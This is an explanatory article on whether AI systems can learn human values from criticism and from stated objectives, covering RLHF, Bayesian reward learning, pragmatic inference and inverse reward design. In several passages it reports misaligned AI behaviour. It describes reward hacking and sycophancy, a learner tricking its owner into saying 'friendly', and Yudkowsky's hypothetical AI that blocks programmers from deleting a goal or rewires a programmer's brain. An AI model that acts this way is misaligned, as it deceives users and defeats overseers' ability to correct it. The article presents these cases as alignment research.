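# Whether AI can learn what people value from their criticism, and how stated objectives differ from what people mean

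## What a machine has to work out when it is called "mean"

Value learning is the attempt to have machines infer what people want from evidence, such as their choices, ratings and complaints, instead of having someone write it all down in advance. It belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Much of this evidence is criticism. When people call a chatbot's answer cold, preachy or mean, they are using evaluative words, which express a judgment of the answer without specifying what should change. Similarly, people sometimes state an objective but mean something else by it. Researchers disagree about whether a machine can work out what people mean in either case, and about how much it would help if it could.

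Suppose a student gives an essay to a writing assistant. The assistant is a language model, a program trained first to predict text and then to answer people. It writes that the thesis is vague, the second paragraph repeats the first, the conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence, and the essay would probably earn a C. The student replies, "That was mean."

The student could mean at least six things by this.

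| What the student may mean | What would have to change |
|---|---|
| The wording was harsh | The phrasing; the same faults could stay in the same order |
| The comment listed faults and gave no praise | The selection, so that it also covers what works |
| The verdict was unfair | The judgement itself, after a second look at the essay |
| The moment was wrong, say an hour before the deadline | The timing; the same comment would have been welcome a week earlier |
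| The student wants comfort | Nothing in the comment; the next message should be kind |
| The student wants a better mark | Nothing, if the C was right |

These changes can conflict. Softer wording doesn't help a student whose essay the assistant misread, because the mistake remains. Raising the mark is right if the verdict was unfair, but if the student only wanted a higher one, it is sycophancy, which means telling people what pleases them even when it is untrue or against their interests. A reply that softens the wording, adds praise and takes back the C isn't a safe default either, because it is wrong whenever the C was right.

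Even a machine that interprets the criticism correctly still has to work out how widely it applies. Perhaps this student dislikes bluntness, or students in general do, or only people who have been up all night writing. Another student may have asked for exactly this comment. The word "mean" does narrow the possibilities a little because it is a thick term, one that describes as well as judges. It identifies the fault as some kind of unkindness, which "bad" would not.

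### From a complaint to a number

The assistant can respond to the complaint within the conversation, as it would to any other text. Changing how it treats later students usually takes training. The kind of training that matters most here uses a reward function, which is a rule that gives each behaviour a score, and adjusts the system so that it scores higher.

Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* gives a simple example of what can go wrong. A programmer wanted his Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to stop bumping into furniture. He connected it to a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting a large set of numbers, then rewarded it for speed and penalized it whenever its front bumper hit something. The vacuum started driving backwards all the time. This did well under his rule because the vacuum kept its speed and its front bumper touched nothing.

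The stated objective, what people tell or train a system to achieve, was to go fast without hits at the front. The intended objective, what the programmer wanted, was to leave the furniture alone. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a master list of such cases, uses "specification gaming" only for solutions that satisfy the literal objective but defeat its purpose, and it leaves out solutions that are merely poor. Specification gaming is also commonly called reward hacking, and current language models do it too.

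The programmer could fix this case by putting a sensor on the back and penalising hits there too. The same fix wouldn't work for meanness, because no sensor detects it the way one detects a collision.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a programmer who wants a future AI to promote happiness. The programmer has to write code for a utility function, a rule that assigns every possible world a number in proportion to the happiness in it. But "computer languages do not contain terms such as 'happiness' as primitives", which are a language's built-in elements. Defining happiness through other human concepts doesn't solve the problem, because those concepts need definitions too, and the definitions must eventually end in mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers. Bostrom expected the same trouble with justice, freedom or democracy. He called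 the task of getting human values into a machine the value-loading problem.

"Mean" is no easier to define than "happiness". A rule that counts harsh adjectives would miss a politely worded sneer and penalize a frank comment that another student had asked for.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, thought Bostrom had made too much of this. *Superintelligence 20*, a post from an online reading group on the book, reproduces his objection. Davis compared Bostrom's argument to the 1960s case against machine intelligence, which held that a device that only manipulates registers could not produce anything so complicated. The comparison is fair on one point, because programs have learned to recognise faces from examples even though nobody has defined a face in terms of memory addresses. So the lack of a definition doesn't show that a machine can't acquire the concept. But somebody still has to supply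 the examples and a way of scoring how the machine interprets them.

### Training from people's ratings

People can often recognise good performance when they can neither define it nor demonstrate it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed how to get a reward function for such tasks. One of their examples was a backflip by a simulated robot. They showed a person two clips of the robot's attempts, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. Then they fitted a function r, which gives each clip a score, to the answers. In simplified notation the rule is:

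P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If the two scores are equal, the person should pick each clip half the time. A lead of one point predicts a 73% chance of picking the higher-scoring clip, and a lead of two points predicts 88%. The fitting procedure adjusts r to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Chess ratings work in much the same way, using the gap between two players' Elo points to estimate who will win. Only the gaps matter, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the predictions. The robot trains to raise r while people compare clips, and about an hour of human time was enough for behaviours such as the backflip.

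Brian Christian, a writer on alignment quoted in Quanta Magazine, thought it was no great stretch to replace "backflip" with "kindness". The Quanta article expresses more doubt, because kindness depends on context in ways that a backflip doesn't. People want an assistant to be truthful, but they sometimes also want it to soften the truth to avoid insulting anyone, and the assistant given the C-grade essay has to do both.

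Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to a broad range of written requests. They worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and started from GPT-3, a model that continued whatever text it received. Their recipe had three steps:

1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This took about 13,000 prompts.
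2. For some 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second language model whose output is a single score. The rule that links scores to choices is the one above.
3. The first model wrote fresh answers, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) made high-scoring answers more likely.

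In the last step the model did not simply maximise the score. For each answer the main quantity was:

r(answer) − β × log( p_new(answer) / p_imitation(answer) )

Here p_new is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, and p_imitation is the probability it gave after step 1. An answer that has become much more likely since step 1 is penalised, and β sets the size of the penalty. This is meant to limit how far training can exploit the reward model's errors. The contractors preferred the results by a wide margin. They even favoured the answers of a small model trained this way over those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size.

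The contractors, however, were ranking answers to somebody else's request. Ouyang and colleagues asked them to infer what the writer of the prompt wanted, and acknowledged that the writer might have wanted something different from what they inferred. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which the researchers called quite high for such a complex task, but they still disagreed on more than a quarter of the comparisons.

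A ranking also doesn't record why the rater preferred an answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, Lambert (2025) contrasts a blunt and a warm answer to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt one tells the user to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The warm one begins by calling the situation stressful, then suggests a single practice run and one or two points for the audience to remember. But the warm answer is also longer and more specific, so a rater who prefers it may be rewarding the sympathy, the length or the usefulness. The reward model gets the same data point in each case. Lambert lists a bias towards length among the method's known problems, and calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

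Developers now use this procedure alongside others. In Lambert's account, preference training comes between training a model to imitate good answers and a newer kind of training on tasks whose results a program can verify, such as mathematics problems. Most of the recent innovation has been in the newer kind. A program cannot check whether a comment was mean the way it checks a sum, so developers still rely largely on preference training for tone.

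A developer also doesn't have to rely on a single score. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a weighted mixture of signals about whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. One update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the mixture. OpenAI wrote that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong", which is less specific than the student's criticism.

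### Understanding, objective and action

People who debate whether machines can learn what people value often treat three questions as one. Can the system tell what the speaker meant? Does its training objective capture that meaning? Does the system act on that meaning?

Like the vacuum, a language model can fail because its objective is wrong, even if it understands what people mean. Suppose the assistant could correctly explain, when asked, that the student thought the C was unfair. If raters generally preferred gentle comments to blunt ones, training may still have made a gentle apology the most likely reply, leaving the unfair C in place. A good objective doesn't guarantee good conduct either, because training shapes behaviour on the cases it covers, and the assistant may meet a student unlike any the raters had in mind.

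The value-loading problem has more than one version. Bostrom's passage about happiness concerns writing the objective down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, credited Bostrom with the term in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), but described it as the problem of building superintelligences that *want* good outcomes. A machine might pass every test on the meaning of "happiness" and still not pursue good outcomes.

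*Superintelligence 21*, from the same reading group, contains an example close to the student's. The owner of an AI keeps calling its actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner might come to do whatever makes the owner say the word most often, including tricking the owner. A value learner would treat the word as evidence of something hidden and pursue that instead. It would gain nothing by tricking the owner, because that would only make the evidence less reliable. If the word were "mean", the reinforcement learner could avoid hearing it by praising every essay, while the value learner would have to find out what was wrong with its comment.

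One participant in the discussion objected that the examples can't distinguish the two machines, because getting the owner to say "friendly" fits the training data just as well as being friendly does. Another reply was that a machine has no reason to tamper with the word if it treats the word as a consequence of friendliness. That seems right, but it assumes that somebody knows how to make a machine treat the word as evidence of friendliness.

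Researchers and philosophers have taken at least six positions on these questions. One treats criticism as statistical evidence about preferences that the machine can't observe. Another extends this to stated objectives, so that the machine treats a reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind, not as an order. A more optimistic camp holds that language models have already learned what people mean from the enormous amount of human writing they were trained on. Others object that criticism underdetermines what the speaker wants, because several hypotheses about the speaker's wishes fit all the available criticism equally well. Some philosophers go further and argue that nobody can translate "mean" into a neutral description, so only someone who grasps the point of the judgement can apply the word to new cases. Many alignment researchers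 reply that the hard part is getting a system to act on what it understands, not getting it to understand.

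## The view that criticism is evidence about hidden preferences

The first of these positions treats "That was mean" as a kind of measurement. The assistant can't observe the student's preferences about comments on essays, but what the student says depends on them, much as a thermometer's reading depends on the temperature. A single remark may be inaccurate, but a learner with a rough idea of how preferences produce remarks can infer the preferences from the remarks.

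This view requires very little of the critic. The student doesn't have to define meanness, or even know which part of the comment hurt. The learner forms only a belief about the student, so a later remark can overturn what an earlier one suggested. Praise, complaints, orders and explanations can all inform the same belief. The calculations also measure how uncertain that belief is, which can help a developer decide what to ask next.

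Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, turned the idea into a procedure simple enough to follow by hand.

### From a remark to a set of weights

The procedure describes behaviour by its features, which are properties it either has or lacks. It assumes that the teacher, meaning whoever gives the feedback, attaches a hidden weight to each feature. The reward is the weighted sum:

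R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Kφ_K

Each φ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if absent. A weight w is positive if the teacher likes the feature and negative if the teacher dislikes it. The learner has to find these weights. Three features are enough for the essay example, and the assistant's comment had all of them: blunt wording, listed faults and no praise.

The learner then extracts two things from each remark. One is its sentiment, a number for how positive or negative it is. Sumers and colleagues got this from VADER, an existing program that scores text between −1 and 1, and multiplied the result by 30. The other is the set of target features, the ones the remark is about. These depend on which of three forms the feedback takes:

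| Form | Example from the experiment | Target features | A student's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Not a good move" (−10) | Those of whatever the learner just did | "That was mean" |
| Imperative | "Top left would have been better" (+17) | Those of the action the learner should have taken | "You should have started with what works" |
| Descriptive | "I think Yellow is bad" (−16) | Those that the words name | "The wording was harsh" |

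Earlier methods usually accepted only one of these forms of feedback. This approach converts each form into a sentiment and a list of targets, so all of them can update a single belief. Researchers are still developing this part. *MAVRL* (2026), for instance, uses a separate formula for how preferences produce each type of feedback, and updates one shared belief from all of them.

"That was mean" is evaluative, so the procedure treats all three features of the comment as its targets, without favouring any of them. It also ignores the difference between "mean" and "bad", except for any difference in their VADER scores. This step therefore loses the hint that the fault was some kind of unkindness.

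### Working the essay example

The last step is Bayesian linear regression. "Bayesian" means that the learner starts from a belief, the prior, and revises it with each piece of evidence. "Regression" means that it looks for weights that explain the sentiments it has received. The assumed relation is:

sentiment = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_Kw_K + noise

The f values mark the target features, and the procedure scales them to sum to 1. With three targets, each f is 1/3, so the learner predicts a sentiment close to the average of the three weights.

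Sumers and colleagues started every weight at a mean of 0 with a variance of 25, which puts about 95% of the probability between −10 and 10. They set the variance of the noise to 0.5, a typical error of 0.7 on a scale from −30 to 30, so the learner treats sentiment scores as almost exact.

Each remark moves each weight by this rule:

change in wᵢ = (observed sentiment − expected sentiment) × Cov(wᵢ, f·w) / (Var(f·w) + 0.5)

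Here f·w is the weighted sum above without its noise. The fraction measures how closely a weight is related to the quantity the remark was about.

Suppose "That was mean" has a sentiment of −15. The learner expected 0, so the surprise is −15. The average of three independent weights with variance 25 has a variance of 25/3, or 8.33, and each weight's covariance with that average is also 8.33. The fraction is 8.33/8.83, or 0.943, so all three weights move to −14.2.

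Later the assistant sends a reply that lists faults but words them gently and includes some praise. The student likes it, and the answer has a sentiment of +10. Only one feature is a target this time, yet all three weights move:

| Feedback so far | Blunt wording | Listed faults | No praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "That was mean" (−15) | −14.2 | −14.2 | −14.2 |
| A warm answer to listed faults alone (+10) | −24.9 | +9.3 | −24.9 |

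The blame shifts because the first complaint left the learner much more certain about the average of the weights than about any single weight. Its standard deviation was 0.7 for the average and 4.1 for each weight. An average of about −15 means that the three weights add up to about −45. If listing faults is worth about +10, the other two must add up to about −55. The prior, which favours weights near zero, pulls that total back to about −50, or −24.9 each.

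The estimated weights on blunt wording and missing praise are still equal, because both features were present in the first comment and absent from the second. The student's two remarks provide a lot of information about the sum of these weights but none about their difference, whose variance is still exactly 50, as it was before the student said anything. Even a hundred more complaints about comments that are blunt and lack praise wouldn't reduce that variance or make the estimates unequal.

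The learner can separate the effects of the two features only if some replies have one without the other. Suppose a third reply is blunt but praises the essay and lists no faults, and the student's answer is neutral (sentiment 0). The weight on bluntness then rises to −0.9 and the weight on missing praise falls to −45.0, so the learner attributes the student's earlier criticism mainly to the lack of praise.

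That may be right, but −45 is nine standard deviations from where the weight started, which is suspicious. The extreme value comes partly from the tiny noise variance and partly from the assumption that features add up. The student may mind blunt wording only when no praise comes with it, and a weighted sum can't represent this without a feature for the combination.

### Reasons and questions

The student could separate the two faults by saying "The wording was harsh," which is descriptive and targets only bluntness. If this were the student's first comment, again with a sentiment of −15, it would move the weight on bluntness to −14.7 and leave the other two weights at 0.

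Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, measured how much a stated reason helps when features always occur together. A simulated robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training for any one task, the larger cube always had the same colour, so a preference for large cubes explained the comparisons as well as a preference for, say, red ones. After training, the researchers swapped the colours.

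A reward model that learned picking and placing from comparisons alone chose correctly between picking attempts 60% of the time, while one that also received the reason "the cube is larger" reached 82%. The second model's training split its internal description of each attempt into a part that lines up with the stated reason and a remainder, and made the first part account for the preference. When the models worked from camera images, the gap was wider, with 17% for comparisons alone and 71% with reasons. In a larger set of four tasks, though, the same method did slightly worse on one than comparisons alone. A program also generated all the preferences and reasons. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes reliable reasons, but students don't always know why a comment hurt them.

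A system can also ask people about their preferences. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use the same weighted sum and the same kind of belief for robots that learn from demonstrations. Their robot identifies which features the demonstrations left unclear, then forms a starting belief that discards its conclusions about those features and keeps what it learned about the rest. It offers the person two behaviours that differ in the unclear features and explains what to look at when choosing. In simulation, this starting belief beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with human users, the starting belief and the explanations each improved the result.

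For the essay, such a question would show the student two equally blunt comments, one with praise and one without. A developer can use the existing regression to choose this question, because the variance that is still 50 shows where the uncertainty is.

### Learning from human teachers

Sumers and colleagues tested their procedure on ordinary language by having 104 pairs of people play an online game. One player, the learner, had eight seconds per round to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. Only the other player, the teacher, could see what the shapes were worth. After each of the ten rounds, the teacher could send the learner any messages they liked.

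Evaluative feedback appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptive feedback in 34% and imperative feedback in 6%. Teachers tended to begin with descriptions and switch to evaluations as the learner improved. When learners did badly in the sixth round, the trend reversed. Evaluations were thus most common when the learner already had a fair idea of what the teacher wanted. A user who says "That was mean" to an assistant that has no such idea is giving an evaluation at the stage where these teachers usually explained more.

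The researchers then recruited 148 more people and paired each with one of three artificial learners. The scores below are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over ten rounds:

| Learner | Score with live teachers |
|---|---|
| Literal model | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic model | 42.8 |
| Human, from the first experiment | 44.3 |

The literal model is the procedure described above. The network got no rules about sentiment or targets and learned to predict the weights directly from the earlier messages. The pragmatic model, explained below, came close to the human learners, even though the humans saw their score after every round and the models had only the teacher's words.

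In another test, which bears more directly on criticism, the researchers gave the models one form of feedback at a time, drawn from all the teachers in the first experiment, and scored them on 100 new levels. The pragmatic model scored 58.2 with descriptions and 50.4 with evaluations, but only 31.7 with imperatives. Praise and blame were enough for it to learn a good deal about what people wanted. This is the best evidence for the view in either of the two studies by Sumers and his co-authors, though the game made the task much easier than the essay does. It had only a few colours and shapes, all visible, and they varied from level to level in ways that let the learner work out the value of each one separately.

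### What the pragmatic model adds

A literal reading of an utterance uses only the meaning of its words, while a pragmatic reading infers what the speaker meant from the words, the situation and what else the speaker could have said. Sumers and colleagues' pragmatic model makes this inference using two assumptions based on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation.

The first assumption is that people mention things for a reason. Teachers often wrote just "pink circles" or "top left", which the sentiment tool VADER scores as neutral. The literal model uses that score unchanged, as evidence that pink circles are worth about nothing. The pragmatic model applies the assumption and gives the message a sentiment of +15.

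The second assumption is that people mention what matters. After each update, the model makes another update, with a sentiment of −30, for every feature the message did not mention. If the teacher says pink circles are good, the model lowers the value it assigns to every other feature.

These rules suit teachers who mostly name things they like, but the second one goes wrong when applied to a criticism. If a student said "the wording was harsh", the weight on bluntness would fall to −14.7. The follow-up update would then push the weights on listed faults and missing praise towards −30, so the student would appear to object most to things they hadn't mentioned. This problem seldom arose in the game because, as Sumers and colleagues note, teachers rarely described features in negative terms. They report that their neural network also mishandled such descriptions. The near-human score is therefore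 good evidence that a learner gains from assumptions about how people talk, but weaker evidence about learning from complaints.

The two rules are shortcuts for a fuller theory. In cognitive science, the rational speech act framework derives a listener's inferences from a model of the speaker. It has three layers:

Literal listener: L₀(w | u) ∝ 𝓛(u, w)

Speaker: S₁(u | w) ∝ exp(β × U(u, w))

Pragmatic listener: L₁(w | u) ∝ S₁(u | w) × P(w)

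The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", u is the utterance, and w is what the speaker has in mind. The function 𝓛 links utterances to the states of the world they fit. U is how useful the utterance would be to a literal listener, and β is how reliably the speaker chooses the most useful one. P(w) is how likely the listener thought w was beforehand.

Suppose the student says, "Some of your points were fair." This is literally true even if every point was fair, but a student who thought so would have done better to say "all", which is more exact. The pragmatic listener therefore infers from the choice of "some" that the student thought some points were unfair. This inference requires no special rule for "some", and the same reasoning should apply to criticism as well as praise.

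### Instructions, descriptions and how far they reach

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, used this framework to ask what a helpful speaker should say. Their speaker wants the listener to earn as much reward as possible, whereas the speaker in the standard version wants to inform the listener.

The listener in their model picks mushrooms. Green is worth +2, red 0 and blue −2. Spots add 1, stripes take away 1 and a solid cap changes nothing. That makes nine kinds of mushroom, and each patch contains three of them. The speaker can give an instruction, such as "take the spotted red one", or a description, such as "green is +2". If a literal listener is told to take a mushroom that isn't in the patch, it picks one at random.

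The best message depends on the horizon H, the number of patches in which the listener will act on it:

usefulness = (1/H) × reward in this patch + (1 − 1/H) × expected reward in an unknown patch

Suppose a patch has a spotted red mushroom worth 1 point, a striped red one worth −1 and a solid blue one worth −2. The instruction "Take the spotted red one" earns 1 point in this patch but only 0.25 on average in an unknown patch, because that mushroom is usually missing. The description "Green is +2" doesn't help in this patch, where nothing is green and picking at random loses 0.67 points on average, but it earns about 1.28 on average in an unknown patch. Over this patch and one unknown patch, the instruction still earns more, at about 0.6 points per patch compared with 0.3. Over this patch and three unknown patches, the description earns more, at about 0.8 compared with 0.4.

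People behaved much as the model predicts. Ninety-nine participants acted as guides and each advised 28 tourists, producing 2,772 messages. They preferred to give instructions when the tourist would visit only one patch, and descriptions when the tourist would visit more.

The researchers then measured how well different listeners would do in new patches after one of these messages. Perfect choices average 1.75 points and random choices average 0. The literal listener averaged 0.79. The best pragmatic listener, which had to infer both the weights and the horizon from the message, averaged 0.94. It did slightly better than a listener that knew the true horizon (0.93), because participants didn't follow the theory exactly. A listener that always assumed a horizon of one patch averaged 0.83.

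The gain from pragmatic reading came entirely from instructions, where it averaged 0.42 points, because the listener could infer which preferences would lead someone to say "take that one". Reading descriptions pragmatically reduced performance by 0.07 points. The speaker model predicted that people would exaggerate whenever doing so would help the listener, for example by claiming that spots were worth +2. Participants nearly always told the truth, so the listener gave their statements too little weight.

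The horizon also affects how widely the student's complaint applies. "Take out the word 'vague'" is an instruction, and a listener of this kind would apply it mostly to the current comment. "I find blunt feedback hard to take" describes a preference, so it should carry over to the next essay. "That was mean" is an evaluation rather than either of these, and the 2022 model has no evaluative messages. Participants chose their messages from drop-down menus.

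### Features fixed in advance

Every method so far needs someone to supply the features, or a list of candidates, before learning begins. In the mushroom study, the listener also knows exactly what each word refers to. In the earlier game, the researchers could use a list of synonyms to match "pink", "magenta" and "purple" to the same objects.

Only two of the six things the student may have meant, harsh wording and missing praise, are among the three features. If the real problem was an unfair C, the regression still moves bluntness to −14.2, because none of the features covers unfair grading. The assistant would then soften the wording of its next comment but misread the essay again. Adding an "unfair verdict" feature helps only if the assistant can tell when its verdict is unfair, and in that case it might not have given the C.

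Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, use a language model to find the features. It reads pairs of options, writes reasons someone might choose either one, and condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as emotional depth for films. The system learns from a person's choices how much weight they give each dimension. After each choice, it can also show its provisional inferences in plain words so the person can correct them.

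In two preregistered experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films. Predictions of new choices were more accurate when learning used the discovered dimensions than when it used random ones, and people's corrections could improve them further. This removes much of the need for a hand-written list. The dimensions covered only 6% of the variation between answers written by language models, the material closest to the essay comment, compared with 14 to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines. Much of the variation between two texts may not matter to anyone, so the 6% could still include what people care about, but neither experiment used such answers.

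### A teacher assumed to be sincere

The regression also assumes that sentiment reflects what the teacher thinks of the target features. It allows only for random noise that cancels out over time. A student who complains that every C is mean, hoping for a B, pushes the estimate in the same direction each time. After ten such complaints about the same kind of comment, the learner's standard deviation for the average weight would be down to about 0.2 points, and further complaints would make it more confident in the wrong conclusion.

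The experiments gave nobody a reason to behave like this. Teachers in the shape game earned a bonus when the learner scored well, and the mushroom guides were told to be as helpful as they could. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) reports that robot scouts in a game could infer how a user ranked four goals, such as saving time and collecting resources, although the user could only accept or reject their proposals. Accepting or rejecting a proposal gives even less information than saying "That was mean". But the method relies on a cooperative user who picks the feedback that will teach the robots most, and the game assigned the user's goals.

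A defender of this view can reply that it doesn't require critics to be sincere. The speaker model can include whatever aims real speakers have, such as getting a better mark. Suppose one student in five objects to any C, and the other four object half the time when the comment is harsh. One in three complaints about a harsh comment then comes from a student who would have objected to any C, and a learner that knew these rates could discount the complaint accordingly. But the learner would need another source for the rates, because the complaint reads the same in both cases.

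## The view that a stated objective is evidence, not an order

Developers give the assistant an objective before any student complains, and they can be as inexact as students. A developer who tells it to "praise the essay" may have been thinking only of good essays, so the objective doesn't settle what the assistant should do with a bad one. The second position treats a stated objective the way the first treats criticism, as a clue to what a person wants, and one that may be incomplete or wrong.

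### Programmers' statements about the goal

Yudkowsky proposed this view in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). He called the goal an AI should ultimately serve "Friendliness". He wanted the AI to hold hypotheses about Friendliness instead of a definition, and to treat whatever the programmers typed as evidence for or against those hypotheses.

He compared this with two other designs. An AI that pursues whatever is stored under the label "Friendliness" can succeed by replacing the contents with an easier goal. An AI that pursues one fixed description can't cheat like that, but it has a reason to resist correction. If it has three goals and the programmers want to delete one, it predicts that blocking them will achieve all three goals and allowing the deletion will achieve only two. If the AI treats the description as an approximation of something outside itself, a correction helps it get closer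 to the real goal.

Yudkowsky used numbers he admitted were invented to show how an AI could treat a programmer's statement as evidence. Suppose the AI is 90% sure that an action is Friendly. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, the action is unFriendly in 10,000, and in 9,000 of these a programmer says so. In the other 90,000 it is Friendly, and in only 9 of those does a programmer mistakenly call it unFriendly. If the AI hears "unFriendly", 9,009 worlds remain possible, and the programmer is right in 9,000 of them. The probability that the action is unFriendly rises from 10% to 99.9%. The size of this increase depends heavily on false alarms being rare. If programmers wrongly objected to 5% of Friendly actions, an objection would raise the probability to only 67%.

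He also wrote four short dialogues in which a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI concludes that it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer. The first AI sees no reason to accept a correction. The second aims to make the programmer satisfied with its goals, so it proposes to rewire his brain. The third accepts the correction but has already transformed the American Midwest. The fourth checks with the programmer before acting, because it has been wrong about its goals before and a ten-second delay does very little harm.

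Attaching probabilities to goals isn't enough to get this behaviour. Yudkowsky warned that if certain signals simply raise or lower the strength of a system's goals, the system will probably end up pursuing the signals, even if its programmers call those strengths probabilities.

### Working backwards from the objective

In his example, Yudkowsky specifies how often programmers mislabel an action, but not how a person comes to state one objective while intending another. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) models this. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She expects dirt and grass, and writes a reward function that works on both. The robot then encounters lava, to which her function gives an arbitrary value.

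A reward function that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on dirt and grass. So the fact that Alice left lava out is no evidence that she doesn't mind it. The general assumption is that designers tend to choose objectives that produce the behaviour they really want in the situations they have in mind:

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp( β × E[ w\*·φ(ξ) ] )

- w̃ is the stated objective and w\* the intended one. Both are lists of weights on features, as in the regression from criticism.
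- M̃ is the set of situations the designer had in mind.
- ξ is one course of behaviour and φ(ξ) lists its features, so w\*·φ(ξ) is what that behaviour is worth under the intended objective.
- E takes the average over the behaviour of a system that follows w̃ in M̃.
- β is how reliably the designer picks a good objective. At zero the choice is random, and at high values it is nearly always the best one available.

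The system knows the stated objective and wants the intended one, so it turns the formula around with Bayes' rule:

P(w\* | w̃, M̃) ∝ [ exp( β × w\*·φ̃ ) / Z(w\*) ] × P(w\*)

Here φ̃ is the list of average feature values that the stated objective produces in M̃, and P(w\*) is the probability the system assigned to w\* beforehand. Z(w\*) is the sum of the same exponential over every objective the designer could have stated. Dividing by it keeps an intended objective from looking likely merely because it gives everything a high reward.

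Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this as a pragmatic reading of a reward function, with the designer as the speaker. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the set of possible intended objectives can differ from the set of possible stated ones, so the designer may intend an objective they could not have written down.

### Why the assistant asks

Suppose the developer who wrote "praise the essay" had only good essays in mind and could also have written "appraise the essay honestly". On a good essay, both instructions produce praise, and praise is worth +1 whether the developer wants praise for its own sake or an honest appraisal. A developer with either intention would therefore choose each wording half the time, whatever the value of β. If the assistant gave each intention a 50% probability before reading the instruction, those probabilities stay the same afterwards.

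Then a bad essay arrives, and the two intentions come apart:

| Reply | Value if praise was intended | Value if honest appraisal was intended | Expected value | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | +1 | −2 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Honest criticism | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Ask first | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

An assistant that takes the instruction literally looks only at the first column of values and praises the essay. One that treats the instruction as evidence asks the developer, because asking has both the highest expected value and the best worst case. The 0.5 for asking could be a gain of 1 for doing the right thing afterward, minus 0.5 for the delay. Even if the developer's answer misled the assistant one time in ten, asking would still be worth 0.25 on average.

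How long the assistant keeps asking depends on its decision rule. If it maximises expected value, it keeps asking while the probability that praise was intended is between 25% and about 83%. If it plans for the worst case, it keeps asking until it has ruled out one of the two intentions, even if the other is 99% likely.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose worst-case planning because, in their setting, maximising the expected reward amounts to acting on the average of the possible reward functions, which discards the uncertainty that their method estimates. They acknowledge the drawback that the robot avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava.

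Worst-case planning also needs a common zero point for the two intentions. Adding 10 to every value in the honest-appraisal column doesn't change the developer's preferences among the three replies under either intention, and asking still has the highest expected value. But the worst cases become +1 for praise, −1 for criticism and +0.5 for asking, so the assistant praises the bad essay. In a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by measuring rewards relative to what the robot would usually have encountered in training. Setting the value of praising a good essay to zero under both intentions would solve the problem here too.

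"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in Lavaland, a set of simple grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps also had 5% lava. When the robot had a feature for each kind of terrain, including lava, inverse reward design with worst-case planning reliably kept it away from the lava. In a harder version, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 raw measurements for each cell. The method still worked well when the designer's reward was a direct function of those measurements. It did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier's labels of each cell as dirt, grass or target. The method looks for rewards that are weighted sums of the measurements, and a reward based on the labels is not such a sum, so the method had to find weights that matched the labelled behaviour as well as work out how uncertain those weights were.

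The same inference could have helped the Roomba. While the vacuum drove forwards, a rule against front hits and a rule against all hits led to the same behaviour. With this inference, the vacuum wouldn't have treated rear hits as acceptable, though it would still have needed a way to detect them.

### Assistance games

Inverse reward design makes one inference from one stated objective. An assistance game extends it to a continuing exchange. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell introduced the idea in 2016 under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". A person and a machine take actions in the same world, and both receive the same reward:

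R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state of the world, a_H is the person's action and a_R the machine's. θ stands for the person's preferences, which determine the reward but which only the person knows. The machine tries to maximise a reward it can't calculate with certainty, so it gains by learning about θ. The person gains from teaching it, and may choose an action that is less useful now because the machine can learn more from it. Stuart Russell, one of the four, has since argued that AI systems in general should work this way, uncertain about human preferences and using people's behaviour as evidence of them.

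In the essay case, the machine can ask the developer. Yudkowsky had already explained why asking helps even when the AI has no idea what the answer will be. Whichever hypothesis about the goal is correct, the AI might have a 90% chance of choosing correctly if it asks, compared with 50% if it guesses.

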